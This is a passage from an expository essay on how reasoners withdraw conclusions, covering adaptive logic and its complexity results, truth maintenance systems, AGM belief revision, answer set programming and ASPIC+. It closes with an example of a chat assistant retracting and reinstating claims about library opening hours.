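- (q∧¬q)∨(rᵢ∧¬rᵢ), for every i
- ((q∧¬q)∨(rᵢ∧¬rᵢ)) ⊃ (rᵢ∧¬rᵢ), for every i

The auditor derives s, presuming that the file is consistent about the safe. Then she reads that it is contradictory about the safe or about clerk 1, so s goes OUT. The other premise about clerk 1 tells her that the contradiction concerns clerk 1, and s comes back IN. Then she turns to clerk 2. She can answer every doubt, so s is finally derivable, but there is no finite stage after which s stays IN however she goes on. (An auditor who notices the pattern can see at once that all the doubts will dissolve. In doing so she reasons about her proof, rather than adding lines to it.)

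Horsten and Welch conclude that final derivability requires infinite proofs even under Reliability, which Batens had denied. This is partly because their version of the logic never erases marks, so final derivability requires a line that no extension can mark. In this example, the first such line comes after infinitely many others. Odintsov and Speranski (2013), in *Computability Issues for Adaptive Logics in Multi-Consequence Standard Format*, allow marked lines to become unmarked again, as Batens does, and prove that finite proofs with finite extensions are then enough for Reliability. So Batens was right about the definition, but that doesn't help someone who plans to wait until the doubts stop, because new doubts keep arising in this example.

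### How hard is the question?

Horsten and Welch set out to measure how difficult it is to tell what is finally derivable. Their results concern decidable sets of propositional premises. Propositional premises contain no "all" or "some", and a set is *decidable* if a computer can tell whether any given sentence is in it. The sets may be infinite, which matters because many important theories, including the standard axioms for arithmetic, have no finite list of axioms.

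Batens's conjecture that a decision method exists for such sets too is false, even when the premises are consistent. For consistent premises, the adaptive consequences are the same as the classical ones, and for some decidable, consistent sets of propositional premises, no computer can decide what follows classically. Horsten and Welch then asked how far from decidable the adaptive consequences can be.

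Logicians rank such questions by the quantifiers it takes to state them. Give every sentence a number n, and let P be a relation that a computer can check for any particular numbers. A set of sentences is Σ⁰₁ if n belongs to it exactly when there is a number u such that P(u, n). A program can try u = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the check succeeds, so the Σ⁰₁ sets are the ones that have a positive test. A set is Σ⁰₃ if n belongs to it exactly when

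> there is a w such that, for every v, there is a u such that P(w, v, u, n).

Final derivability under Reliability has this form, because it requires an argument for A such that every doubt about its presumptions is dissolved by some derivation. Horsten and Welch prove that deciding final derivability is never harder than deciding Σ⁰₃ statements and is sometimes exactly as hard. They build a set of premises that supplies infinitely many arguments for a sentence pₙ, one for each w. Each argument relies on its own presumption, and for each v there is a doubt about that presumption, which dissolves only if the check P succeeds for some u. So pₙ is finally derivable exactly when the Σ⁰₃ statement is true, and they can encode any Σ⁰₃ question in this way. Someone who could always answer such questions could tell whether a given computer program halts on all but finitely many inputs, which is harder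 than telling whether it halts on one.

Waiting longer may not help even if the auditor accepts less than certainty. Suppose she can give a running verdict of "yes" or "no" on each sentence and change it as often as she likes, provided that she eventually settles on the right answer. She need not know when she has settled. Horsten and Welch show that for some sets of premises no algorithm can do this for every sentence, or even just for the sentences that are finally derivable or just for those that are not. In such cases, a reasoner's verdict on some sentences will never settle on the right answer, however long it waits.

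Horsten and Welch originally gave Σ⁰₃ as the answer for Minimal Abnormality too. Verdée (2009), in *Adaptive logics using the minimal abnormality strategy are Π¹₁-complex*, proved that this was wrong. Under this strategy, the consequences of some decidable sets are Π¹₁-complete, which means they are as hard as any Π¹₁ question. Horsten and Welch (2009) cite Verdée's proof in an erratum, *The undecidability of propositional adaptive logic*. The Σ⁰₃ result for Reliability still stands.

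A set is Π¹₁ if n belongs to it exactly when some statement of arithmetic about n and X is true for every set X of whole numbers. The quantifiers in a Σ⁰₃ statement range over single numbers, which one can write down and try in turn, but there are uncountably many sets of numbers, and nobody can write down an infinite one member by member. Minimal Abnormality leads to such questions because it requires an argument for A under every diagnosis of what is wrong with the premises, and when there are infinitely many premises, a diagnosis can be an infinite set of abnormalities. Odintsov and Speranski call the result "not even arithmetical", which means that no chain of "there is a number" and "for every number", however long, can express it.

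These are worst cases, and the premises that produce them are artificial. Odintsov and Speranski prove that if only finitely many abnormalities are unreliable, then the consequences of a decidable set of premises have a positive test under both strategies. But their test uses a complete list of the unreliable abnormalities, and the reasoner may have no way of knowing that her list is complete. Horsten and Welch also find that even a finite set of premises can be as hard as Σ⁰₃ once the language includes "all" and "some".

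### A case where waiting works

With finitely many propositional premises, the reasoner can always find out. Batens describes a procedure for Reliability that stops after finitely many steps with the right answer. It is *goal-directed*, meaning that the reasoner starts from the conclusion G she is interested in and brings in a premise only if it might help. Each line lists the abnormalities she presumes false and what she would still have to derive to get the line's formula. The procedure has three phases.

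- **Phase 1: find an argument.** The reasoner tries to derive G, presuming some set Θ of abnormalities to be false. If she succeeds with no presumptions at all, the answer is yes. If she runs out of arguments, the answer is no. If she finds an argument that relies on Θ, she goes to phase 2.
- **Phase 2: look for a doubt.** She tries to derive the disjunction of the abnormalities in Θ. If she can derive it outright, the argument fails, and she goes back to phase 1 to look for another. If she can derive it only by presuming some further set Λ of abnormalities to be false, she has a possible doubt and goes to phase 3. If she runs out of doubts, the argument stands and the answer is yes.
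- **Phase 3: test the doubt.** She tries to derive the disjunction of the abnormalities in Λ outright. If she can, Λ is enough to account for the trouble, so she drops the doubt and returns to phase 2 to look for another. If she can't, the doubt is genuine and the argument from phase 1 fails.

In one of Batens's examples, the question is whether s follows from the premises p, ¬p∨s, r⊃t, ¬p∨q and ¬q. Suppose the clerk was in (p), either she was not in or she signed for the parcel (¬p∨s), either she was not in or the alarm was off (¬p∨q), and the alarm was not off (¬q). The premise r⊃t is unrelated.

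In phase 1, the reasoner derives s from the first two premises, presuming that the file is consistent about the clerk. In phase 2, she finds that the statements about the alarm imply that the clerk was not in if the file is consistent about the alarm, so the file may be contradictory about the clerk. In phase 3, she tries to show that the file is contradictory about the alarm, which would explain the conflict. She fails, so the doubt about s remains. She returns to phase 1, finds no other argument for s, and answers no. The procedure takes twenty lines and does not use r⊃t.

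The question about the cash turns out differently in the auditor's original file. Phase 2 also raises a doubt about the safe, but in phase 3 the public holiday proves outright that the file contradicts itself about the clerk. The doubt then lapses, and the answer is yes. If the auditor had waited until the end to assert that the cash was untouched, they would never have had to withdraw the claim.

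A system that keeps a finite record of propositional claims could therefore wait, running the procedure before it asserts anything. It would then never have to retract a claim because of its own further reasoning about the same record. But the wait might be long. The obvious way to check what follows in CLuN is to use the kind of truth table that Horsten and Welch describe, which treats every negated formula as a separate letter. With fifty letters and negated formulas in total, such a table can have about a quadrillion rows. A goal-directed search avoids much of this work when most of the record is irrelevant, but not when all the claims in the record are relevant to one another.

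The policy also doesn't prevent retractions caused by new premises, such as the caretaker's report about the safe. If the record contains general claims with "all" or "some", the procedure may never stop, although its answer is right if it does.

Batens suggests that a reasoner could draw conclusions in an ordinary dynamic proof, switch to the goal-directed procedure to check one that seems important, and then return to the dynamic proof. A careful person does roughly the same, saying most things on the evidence so far but double-checking before signing a report.

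### Is a proof that can fail still a proof?

Horsten and Welch think their results count against adaptive logic as an account of reasoning. They quote the logician Alonzo Church, who objected to an earlier system with infinitely long proofs that a proof is "something which carries finality of conviction" and that people must be able to check it. An infinite proof does not meet this standard, and a finite adaptive proof often leaves open whether its conclusion will stand. They also doubt that people who reason from inconsistent premises do anything so complicated. Some basic systems of relevant logic, which require the two parts of a conditional to be relevant to each other, turned out to be undecidable, and some logicians took this as evidence that those systems did not capture the ordinary "if". Horsten and Welch consider the problem worse for adaptive logic because its "if" has the ordinary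 truth table.

In *Yes fellows, most human reasoning is complex*, Batens, De Clercq, Meheus and Verdee (2009) accept the complexity but argue that adaptive logics still matter because they make precise many forms of reasoning common in science and everyday life. They also discuss ways to turn dynamic proofs into demonstrations. Batens (2014) adds that a finite adaptive proof is no more complex than a classical one, since each step uses finitely many earlier lines and checking the marks is routine. The complexity lies in determining what is finally derivable. He sees no reason to expect that to be simple, since Gödel's incompleteness theorem already shows that no theory with a positive test can capture all the truths of arithmetic.

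This seems a good reply to the doubt about how people reason. Horsten and Welch show that nobody has a general method for working out final derivability, but people who reason from a faulty theory don't need one. They draw conclusions and withdraw some of them, and a proof at a stage records this process. On Church's point, the two sides mostly disagree about the word "proof". Batens says that dynamic proofs spell out what follows on our "present best insights" into the premises, without establishing the conclusions as unavoidable, and one may decline to call that a proof.

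The dispute over approximation is more substantial. Batens calls the formulas that are IN at a given stage a "fallible but *sensible* estimate" of what is finally derivable. He says the estimate may improve as the proof goes on and never gets worse. Horsten and Welch reply that it does get worse, and that for their difficult premises it is a very poor approximation.

The auditor's proof supports them on the first point. Her verdict on the cash was right after seven lines, wrong after eight, and right again after nine. Her insight into the file never decreased, since at line 8 she knew everything she had known at line 7 and one thing more. So it would be better to say that her grounds for each verdict kept improving, although the verdicts did not always improve. She should still rely on the latest stage, because she has no better information.

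According to Batens, when to stop is a practical decision. At every stage, the reasoner has to decide whether to continue the proof or act on what she has. Seven lines of proof may be enough for the auditor to choose which drawer to open next, but not enough to accuse someone of theft.

This reflects Batens's general view that all knowledge is defeasible. He argues that even infallible reasoning starts from premises that could be wrong. Observation involves interpretation, since we identify a bird as a magpie because what we see fits what we know about magpies and not what we know about other birds. In mathematics, Frege's set theory turned out to be contradictory, and Batens says we do not know that the usual axioms for arithmetic are consistent. He concludes that we can improve our knowledge only by relying on the knowledge we have now. Someone who refused to assert anything until no future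 discovery could overturn it would have very little to say. A reader can accept this about clerks and safes without sharing Batens's doubts about arithmetic.

### Does retraction belong to logic?

If a reasoner can sometimes do without retraction, it is unclear whether retraction belongs in logic alongside assertion, as a second quality of judgement. A sceptic can point out that the theorem about Reliability above defines what follows from what without reference to lines or marks, and that the definition by selected models does the same for both strategies. So retraction seems to be part of how people write proofs, and not part of the logic.

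The sceptic is right that the consequence relation contains no retractions. But a reasoner can have to retract conclusions even when the relation is monotonic. Batens mentions a relation, due to Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor, on which A follows if it follows classically from some consistent part of the premises. A consistent part stays consistent when new premises are added, so this relation is monotonic. In general, though, there is no positive test for consistency. A reasoner may therefore have to draw a conclusion from several premises before she has finished checking whether they are consistent, and withdraw it when she finds that they clash.

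However, the consequence relation contains no assertions either, since we can say that B follows from A without asserting A or B. If being absent from the consequence relation is enough to exclude retraction from logic, it also excludes assertion, and Frege was wrong to give assertion its own sign. Those who think that logic also covers proofs have no such reason to exclude retraction, since the marking rule for withdrawing a line is as exact as any rule for adding one.

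Although every proof needs assertions, a reasoner with a finite propositional record and plenty of time can do without retractions. So retraction seems to be a logical move that reasoners need when they have to commit themselves before the search is over. With infinitely many premises, or with "all" and "some", the search may never end.

Another objection is that the marks depend on which formulas count as abnormalities, and that logic does not settle this. Batens (2012), in *Spoiled for Choice?*, gives an example with the premises p and ¬¬¬p. Classical logicians and most of their rivals would see a contradiction here, with some formula and its negation both true. But if ¬p and ¬¬p are both false, so that negation has a gap, both premises can be true without contradiction. An adaptive logic can presume that there are no contradictions, or no gaps, or that no word changes its meaning between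 sentences. For nearly all premises that have no classical model, the usable results differ from one logic to another. Batens accepts that the reasons for choosing a logic may lie outside logic.

The philosopher Graham Priest would go further. He holds that some contradictions are true and that there is one correct logic, which allows for them. On this view, as Batens reconstructs it, the extra conclusions of an adaptive logic follow from the true logic together with a presumption that most contradictions are false. Retracting one of these conclusions means giving up a presumption, which is a matter of method. Batens asks what Priest would do if every sentence turned out to follow from his own set theory by the true logic. Priest would have to reason from the theory using something weaker and treat the true logic itself as a presumption to follow wherever possible, so what he had counted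 as logic would become part of method.

Batens also replies that the logic is formal because all abnormalities share a logical form. Once someone has chosen that form, the marks depend on nothing else about the subject matter. He adds that using classical logic involves a choice too, since no logic can determine which logic suits a given piece of reasoning. His advice is to "pick a choice and look for counterarguments".

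These replies show that retraction is no less formal than deduction, but the choice of abnormalities matters just as much as before. Batens describes an adaptive logic that tolerates every kind of abnormality at once, and uses it to work out what each narrower choice would yield. Someone still has to choose, and the choice determines which claims a reasoner will ever take back. For example, an auditor who presumes only that the file is free of contradictions will never withdraw a claim on the ground that "the office" meant one building on page 2 and another on page 9, however carefully she marks her lines.

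## How were earlier computer programs built to withdraw conclusions?

Around 1980, when Batens designed his first adaptive logic, programmers in artificial intelligence were also working on how to withdraw conclusions. Their programs solved problems by trying guesses, most of which were wrong, so they needed a way to withdraw whatever they had concluded from the wrong ones. A bibliography from 1980 listed about 250 papers on revising beliefs, according to Almeida and Casals's survey of the field, *From Doyle to AGM* (2026).

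Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) illustrates the difficulty with a small puzzle. A program has to choose 0 or 1 for each of x, y and z and run a slow calculation on each choice. The result for y has to differ from the other two. Trying all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 slow calculations. If the program undoes its latest choice whenever a combination fails, it needs 14. Six would be enough, one for each value of each variable. The program does eight unnecessary calculations, mostly because undoing a choice also erases results that were still good, and because it keeps no record of why a combination failed.

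A *truth maintenance system* keeps that record. It works alongside a *problem solver*, the part of the program that contains the knowledge of the subject and draws the inferences. The problem solver passes each inference to the truth maintenance system, which works out which statements the program should currently accept.

### Doyle's system

The computer scientist Jon Doyle published a truth maintenance system in 1979. In de Kleer's outline of it, every statement has a *node*, and each inference gives a node a *justification*, made up of an *in-list* and an *out-list* of nodes. A justification is valid if every node on its in-list is IN and every node on its out-list is OUT. A node is IN if it has a valid justification that doesn't lead back to the node itself. Otherwise it is OUT, which means the program does not believe the statement, though it does not necessarily believe the opposite.

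The out-list makes retraction possible. A program can conclude from wet grass that it rained, with "the sprinkler was on" on the out-list. If the sprinkler node later comes IN, the justification fails, and the conclusion about rain goes OUT, along with anything that depends on it and has no other support.

The table shows how the system would handle the auditor's file. P is the assumption that the file is consistent about the clerk, and Q is the assumption that it is consistent about the safe. The premises are omitted because they are always IN.

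| Node | In-list | Out-list |
|---|---|---|
| P | – | p∧¬p |
| Q | – | q∧¬q |
| r (the clerk signed for the parcel) | P | – |
| s (the cash is untouched) | Q | – |
| contradiction | P, Q | – |

The last row corresponds to line 8 of the auditor's proof, which showed that P and Q cannot both be true. Before the problem solver reports this conflict, P, Q, r and s are all IN. Afterwards the contradiction node becomes IN too, and the system has to make it OUT again. It traces the justifications back to the assumptions behind the contradiction and picks one as the culprit.

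Suppose the program picks Q. It then adds a justification for q∧¬q with P on the in-list, which in effect means that if the file is consistent about the clerk, it must be contradictory about the safe. Q and s go OUT, while P and r stay IN. If the program had picked P, r would have gone OUT and s would have stayed IN.

Next, the auditor uses the public holiday to show outright that the file contradicts itself about the clerk. The problem solver reports p∧¬p with nothing on either list, so P and r go OUT. The case against Q relied on P, so q∧¬q also goes OUT. Q and s then come back IN, and the problem solver doesn't have to derive s again.

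The adaptive logic reached this verdict at stage 9. But at stage 8, Doyle's system identified the safe as the problem without any evidence, and in the meantime the auditor would have kept asserting that the clerk signed for the parcel.

De Kleer's main complaint is that the system allows only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. If A and B contradict each other, the system works with only one of them, although the contradiction only rules out conclusions that depend on both. The labels may also switch between IN and OUT many times before they settle, and some never do. For instance, if a node's only justification has that same node on its out-list, the node has to be OUT if it is IN, and IN if it is OUT.

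A subtler problem is what de Kleer calls *unouting*. Suppose a statement has two consequences, and the program marks it OUT after deriving only the first. When the statement comes back IN, the first consequence returns with it, but the second is still missing. The program must either find such gaps or repeat work it has already done.

### Sets of assumptions

De Kleer had been writing programs that find faults in electronic circuits. One of them assumed that each component worked, predicted how the circuit should behave, and compared the predictions with measurements. If a prediction and a measurement disagreed, at least one of the assumptions behind the prediction was false. To choose the next measurement, the program had to compare conflicting predictions and the assumptions behind each, which Doyle's system could not do.

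De Kleer therefore labelled each node with the assumptions it depends on. In his terms, an *environment* is a set of assumptions, and a *nogood* is an environment that leads to a contradiction. A node's *label* lists the smallest consistent environments from which the node follows.

When the problem solver reports that a node follows from several others, the system combines one environment from each of their labels in every possible way. It then deletes any combination that contains a nogood or a smaller combination. In de Kleer's example, x+y=1 has the environments {A,B} and {B,C,D} in its label, and x=1 has {A,C} and {D,E}. Together they imply y=0. The four combinations are {A,B,C}, {A,B,D,E}, {A,B,C,D} and {B,C,D,E}. If {A,B,E} is a nogood, the system deletes the second combination because it contains the nogood, and the third because it contains the first. The label of y=0 is then {A,B,C}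 and {B,C,D,E}.

The next table shows how this system processes the auditor's file, including the caretaker's later report that the safe was not locked. A dash marks an empty label.

| | After line 7 | After line 8 | After line 9 | After the caretaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal nogoods | none | {P,Q} | {P} | {P}, {Q} |
| r | {P} | {P} | – | – |
| s | {Q} | {Q} | {Q} | – |
| r∨s | {P}, {Q} | {P}, {Q} | {Q} | – |
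| r∧s | {P,Q} | – | – | – |

Line 8 removes only the support for r∧s, so r still holds under P and s still holds under Q. In a similarly structured example from De Kleer, two defaults each support a conclusion, and a third conclusion needs both defaults. A clash between the first two conclusions affects only the third.

The system closely resembles adaptive logic. The condition {q∧¬q} on line 7 corresponds to the environment {Q}, which states the same presumption positively. If a formula appears on several lines, the conditions of those lines together correspond to its label. The nogood {P,Q} corresponds to the disjunction of abnormalities on line 8. Both systems discard a longer combination once a shorter one accounts for the conflict, so {P} replaces {P,Q} after line 9.

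De Kleer's system deletes an environment that *contains* a nogood, whereas Reliability marks a line whose condition *overlaps* with one. {Q} overlaps with {P,Q} but does not contain it, so s keeps its label in de Kleer's system and goes OUT under Reliability. The normal selections strategy in effect uses de Kleer's test. If we count a statement as believed whenever its label is not empty, the column for line 8 matches that strategy's results.

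The label {P} means only that r is true if the file is consistent about the clerk. This is the weaker claim that Batens's translation extracts from line 6, and the auditor never has to give it up. De Kleer writes that his system avoids "all retraction", and it does so largely by making conditional claims like this one. But to tell someone whether the clerk signed for the parcel, the auditor has to choose an environment to answer from. If that environment later turns out to be a nogood, she has to withdraw her answer.

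Tracking every alternative could take a great deal of computation, since a thousand assumptions have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, or environments. De Kleer says the system remains practical because it stores only the smallest relevant sets and because most contradictions involve just a few assumptions, although one can construct cases it cannot handle. Almeida and Casals count GDE, a diagnostic program that used de Kleer's system, among the few early systems put to real-world use.

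### Contraction and the Levi identity

Truth maintenance systems came with procedures but no general account of what makes a retraction rational. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published one in 1985, now known by their initials as the *AGM theory*. It represents a reasoner's beliefs as a *belief set* K, which contains everything that follows from it. Write Cn(X) for all the classical consequences of X. The theory has three operations:

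- **Expansion**, K + α, adds α and whatever then follows, so K + α = Cn(K ∪ {α}). The result may be inconsistent.
- **Contraction**, K − α, removes α, along with enough other beliefs that α no longer follows.
- **Revision**, K ∗ α, adds α and keeps the result consistent, provided that α is consistent itself.

The *Levi identity*, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed, defines revision in terms of the other two:

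> K ∗ α = (K − ¬α) + α

The reasoner accepts α by first retracting ¬α and then adding α. If Mara learns that the library closes at six, she has to stop believing that it doesn't, which means giving up her belief that it closes at eight. Her original message, "Scratch that", was a contraction without an expansion.

There is usually more than one way to contract. In an example that Almeida and Casals adapt, you believe that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that they are compatriots. Then you learn that Massaguassú is in Brazil. You have to drop at least one of the three beliefs, so if you want to keep as many as possible, you have three options, each keeping two. In *partial meet contraction*, a selection function picks one or more of the options, and you keep the beliefs that all the chosen options share. You lose one belief if it picks a single option, but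 all three if it picks every option, because no belief is in all of them.

After line 8, the largest consistent sets of the auditor's assumptions are {P} and {Q}. Doyle's system picks one of them. The reliability strategy in effect keeps only the assumptions that are in both sets, so it keeps neither P nor Q.

But the AGM theory does not describe the auditor's situation very well. Her first file is inconsistent, so its classical belief set contains every sentence. Even if the file were consistent, she could not discover anything by thinking further, because the theory assumes that she already believes everything that follows from her beliefs. The theory therefore covers external but not internal dynamics. It also doesn't record which beliefs she derived from which, and for Krabbe these derivations determined what else a retraction removes. Later researchers adapted the theory to *belief bases*,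 finite lists of explicit beliefs, partly for these reasons.

### The dispute over recovery

The AGM theory lays down six basic postulates for contraction:

- *Closure*: K − α contains everything that follows from it.
- *Success*: K − α does not contain α, unless α is a logical truth.
- *Inclusion*: K − α contains nothing that was not in K.
- *Vacuity*: if α was not in K, contraction changes nothing.
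- *Extensionality*: contracting by logically equivalent sentences gives the same result.
- *Recovery*: K ⊆ (K − α) + α, so removing α and then adding it back restores every original belief.

Fermé (1998), in *On the Logic of Theory Change*, describes recovery as the most controversial of the six postulates, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* counts it among the most debated topics in the field. Recovery is meant to stop contraction from removing more beliefs than necessary, and it fits some ordinary cases well. In an example from *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery*, someone thinks they have enough money for the movies, realises their wallet is at home, then finds a twenty in a pocket and regains the belief.

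Extending Mara's case gives a counterexample to recovery. She believes that the library closes at eight and therefore that it closes in the evening. When she realises that the notice is out of date, she gives up both beliefs. A librarian then tells her that it does close in the evening. According to recovery, she should now believe again that it closes at eight, although her only evidence for this was the old notice. This requires her to have kept the belief "if the library closes in the evening, it closes at eight" throughout, which she has no reason to believe.

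A belief base avoids this. If "the library closes at eight" was the only item on Mara's list, contraction deletes it, and the librarian's statement adds only what the librarian said. De Kleer's labels give the same result, because "eight" would depend on the assumption that the notice is current, and the librarian's statement does not restore that assumption. Researchers have proposed many forms of contraction without recovery, called *withdrawals*, but Almeida and Casals report that no weaker postulate is widely accepted as a replacement for recovery.

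The dispute over recovery makes no difference to revision. Booth, Chopra and colleagues, in *Belief Liberation (and Retraction)*, point out that the Levi identity gives a proper AGM revision even if the contraction violates recovery. The extra beliefs that recovery keeps in K − ¬α all have the form "if ¬α, then β", and these follow from α anyway. So recovery matters when a reasoner withdraws a claim without replacing it, as an undercutting defeater requires.

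Booth and colleagues also reject inclusion, because dropping one belief can remove the only reason for withholding another. Suppose the auditor hears first that the clerk was out and the safe was unlocked, then that the clerk was in, and finally that if the clerk was in, the safe was locked. She gives priority to newer reports, so she accepts the last two and sets the first aside. Later she has to give up the claim that the clerk was in. She goes through the reports again from newest to oldest, leaving out any that would bring the claim back. The first report no longer conflicts with anything she accepts, so she accepts it too. She now believes that the clerk was out because of that report, and not simply because she retracted the claim that the clerk was in.

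### Answer sets and arguments

Two other approaches matter here because some systems that combine a language model with a logic engine use them.

In *answer set programming*, a programmer writes rules such as "it rained if the grass is wet and not sprinkler", where "not" means that the program cannot derive the statement. The solver then looks for an *answer set*. To test whether a set X of statements is an answer set, we delete every rule that has "not A" for some A in X, then erase the "not" conditions from the other rules. X is an answer set if the resulting rules produce exactly X. If wet grass is the only fact, the answer set contains "wet" and "rained". If we add the fact that the sprinkler was on, the answer set contains "wet" and "sprinkler" but no longer contains "rained".

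Each of Doyle's justifications can be written as a rule of this kind, with "not" before each item on the out-list. The rules "P if not Q" and "Q if not P" together have two answer sets, one with P and one with Q. The rule "A if not A" has none, for the same reason that the self-defeating node never settles. A basic solver recomputes the answer sets from the whole program and keeps no history, so a retraction can be seen only by comparing the results before and after a change.

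*ASPIC+* is a framework for building arguments and working out which of them to accept. Its rules are either strict, meaning they have no exceptions, or defeasible, meaning they can have exceptions. An argument can attack another by denying one of its premises, or by rebutting or undercutting a step that used a defeasible rule. Preferences between arguments can cancel some attacks, and the rest count as defeats.

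An argument is then IN if every argument that defeats it is OUT, and OUT if any argument that defeats it is IN. In the earlier red-lamp example, nothing defeats the argument that the lamps were off, so it is IN. The argument that they were shining on the wall is therefore OUT, and the conclusion that the wall is red is IN again. If two arguments defeat each other and no third argument defeats either one, neither is IN under a cautious version of the framework, while a bolder version allows either one to be IN, but not both.

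### What has to be on record

All of these approaches need someone to supply information in advance, and their guarantees extend only as far as that information does.

| Approach | What it needs in advance | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Doyle's system | Justifications, with possible exceptions on the out-lists | If the labels settle, one set of beliefs with non-circular support and no reported contradiction |
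| De Kleer's system | Justifications and a stock of assumptions | All the smallest consistent sets of assumptions behind each statement, given those justifications |
| AGM revision | A belief set and a preference among ways of giving beliefs up | The new belief is in, and the result is consistent if that belief is |
| Answer set programming | Rules with their exceptions | Answer sets that fit all the rules, if there are any |
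| ASPIC+ | Strict and defeasible rules, and any preferences | Verdicts on arguments that take every successful attack into account |
| Adaptive logic | Premises and the three parts of the logic | Definite marks at each stage, and a definite set of final consequences |

Adaptive logics reduce the work of anticipating exceptions. In Doyle's system, someone has to put the sprinkler on the out-list before the program can consider it, and de Kleer admits that deciding which assumptions to create can be difficult. In an adaptive logic, someone only has to choose the form of the abnormalities, and the conditional rule then records which abnormalities each conclusion assumes to be false.

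Adaptive logics define both the marks at each stage of a proof and final derivability, which is what the premises ultimately support. De Kleer's system does not examine the internal structure of statements, and its labels are complete only relative to the inferences the problem solver has reported so far. The labels therefore correspond to the marks at a stage of an adaptive proof. Truth maintenance has no counterpart to final derivability because it leaves the logic to the problem solver.

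However, the adaptive logics described so far cannot withdraw a premise. Premises have an empty condition, so if the caretaker was mistaken about the safe, the auditor cannot mark that line OUT. De Kleer's system has a similar difficulty with justifications. Deleting one can mean deleting a nogood, restoring other nogoods that it had made redundant, and checking every label again. He recommends attaching an extra assumption to any justification that one might want to retract, and contradicting that assumption to retract it. The auditor could similarly record "the caretaker said that the safe was unlocked" as her premise, and presume that he was right. But she would have to do this before finding out that he was wrong. AGM contraction doesn't require this preparation, because it can remove any belief that isn't a logical truth.

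### What people have built

Almeida and Casals find that programs that follow AGM principles and run efficiently in practice are still rare. Their main examples are Tweety, a general library with operators for revision and contraction, and tools that repair *ontologies*, the formal vocabularies that some databases use to organise knowledge. In the worst case, exact AGM revision takes too much computation for large applications, and programs mostly obtain the preferences it needs in an ad hoc way. Nobody has systematically compared the speed and correctness of the old truth maintenance methods, AGM-based programs and modern logic solvers.

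Almeida and Casals propose using the AGM theory to specify how a program should withdraw beliefs, and the older systems to implement it. For example, a program could use Doyle's dependency records to find each minimal set of beliefs that implies an unwanted claim, then remove at least one belief from each set. They note that the records are not enough on their own, because the sets found this way may not be minimal and the records don't show which beliefs matter more.

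Their method for de Kleer's system needs more changes than they acknowledge. It treats the new information as one more assumption, so some consistent combinations leave it out, whereas AGM revision always accepts the new information. It also treats every consistent combination as one of the largest, but when P and Q are compatible, {P} is consistent and yet smaller than {P, Q}. A programmer would have to consider only the largest consistent combinations that include the new information.

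All these methods work on statements that somebody has already written down as separate items. Almeida and Casals observe that neural networks encode beliefs in their weights, so researchers would need new ways to identify and extract those beliefs before applying these methods to them.

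## What would a language model have to do to retract as a proof does?

A conversation is continuous text, without the labels that show what each line of a proof rests on. We can see what a language model would have to do by rewriting a short conversation as an adaptive proof. Batens devised his rules for proofs, so applying them to a conversation is our interpretation.

### A Tuesday at the library

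A user tells a chat assistant that it is Tuesday and that her library book is due on Friday, and asks whether she can take it back today. The assistant replies that the library is open because it is Tuesday, so she can return the book in person. Then she remembers that today is a public holiday. A few messages later she adds that her branch opens on holidays, meaning that it keeps its usual hours.

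The proof needs three background rules, which count as premises:

- On a Tuesday the library is open, unless today is an exception to the Tuesday hours. Call this exception T.
- If today is a public holiday, then either T is true or this branch is exempt from holiday closures. Call this exemption B.
- Whenever the library is open, its desk accepts returns.

T and B are the abnormalities, so the model treats both as false until the conversation requires otherwise. The lower limit logic is classical logic.

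| Line | Claim | From | Condition | After line 4 | After line 6 | After line 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Today is Tuesday | User | ∅ | IN | IN | IN |
| 2 | The book is due on Friday | User | ∅ | IN | IN | IN |
| 3 | The library is open today | 1, RC | {T} | IN | **OUT** | IN |
| 4 | The user can return the book in person today | 3, RU | {T} | IN | **OUT** | IN |
| 5 | Today is a public holiday | User | ∅ | – | IN | IN |
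| 6 | T or B | 5, RU | ∅ | – | IN | IN |
| 7 | B | User | ∅ | – | – | IN |

After line 6 the unreliable set is {T, B}, so the model has to retract its claims that the library is open and about returning the book. It has not derived that the library is closed. A person would probably add that it is likely to be closed, but that requires a further rule about holidays. Line 7 derives B alone, so the unreliable set shrinks to {B} and both claims return. The claim about the due date has an empty condition, so the model never has to retract it.

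The wording of the presumption matters. If the model had recorded "today is not a holiday" instead of "T is false", line 5 would have refuted the presumption outright, and line 3 would have stayed OUT for good, because today is still a holiday. After the news about the branch, the model could again conclude that the library is open, but on a new line and for a new reason. It would also have to rederive the claim about returning the book.

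### Five jobs

The example involves five separate jobs:

1. Record what each claim presumes. Line 3 needs {T} beside it.
2. Notice that a presumption is in doubt. At line 5 the user has mentioned the holiday, but lines 3 and 4 are still IN. They go OUT only when someone derives line 6.
3. Withdraw everything that depended on the presumption, including line 4, which doesn't mention opening hours.
4. Leave everything else alone. The user still has to return the book by Friday.
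5. Reinstate the withdrawn claims if the doubt is resolved.

In an adaptive proof, the marking definition determines which lines are withdrawn, kept or reinstated. The conditional rule records the assumptions a line depends on. Whoever is writing the proof has to notice the conflicts.

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest existing system for conversations, which divides the work in a similar way. A language model translates each message into operations such as "observe", "undermine" and "revise". A separate program applies these operations to a map of what each claim depends on and whether it still holds. If a premise no longer holds, the program follows the links to find every claim that depends on it, directly or through other claims.

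In 64 test cases where the program had the correct links, it found the right set of claims in 13 cases when it followed only direct links, and in all 64 when it followed indirect links as well. An adaptive proof doesn't have to follow links, because line 4 itself carries the condition {T}.

The two approaches also differ on reinstatement. In He and colleagues' system, a claim that has lost its standing does not regain it. If someone asserts the claim again, it enters the map as a new record with its own support. So once the model is told that the branch opens on holidays, it would have to assert again that the library is open and give a reason.

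### Two records that only grow

An adaptive proof and a context both keep everything added to them, at least in the basic loop that language models use. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what *transformers*, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, can compute. In transformers that generate text, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

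This means that nothing the user says about the holiday can change the internal representation the model formed at the words "the library is open". *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) makes this point about any value mentioned in a conversation, and adds that nothing stops a model from working out what currently applies when it has to act. Similarly, line 3 of an adaptive proof stays as written when the holiday comes up, but its status is recalculated at each stage.

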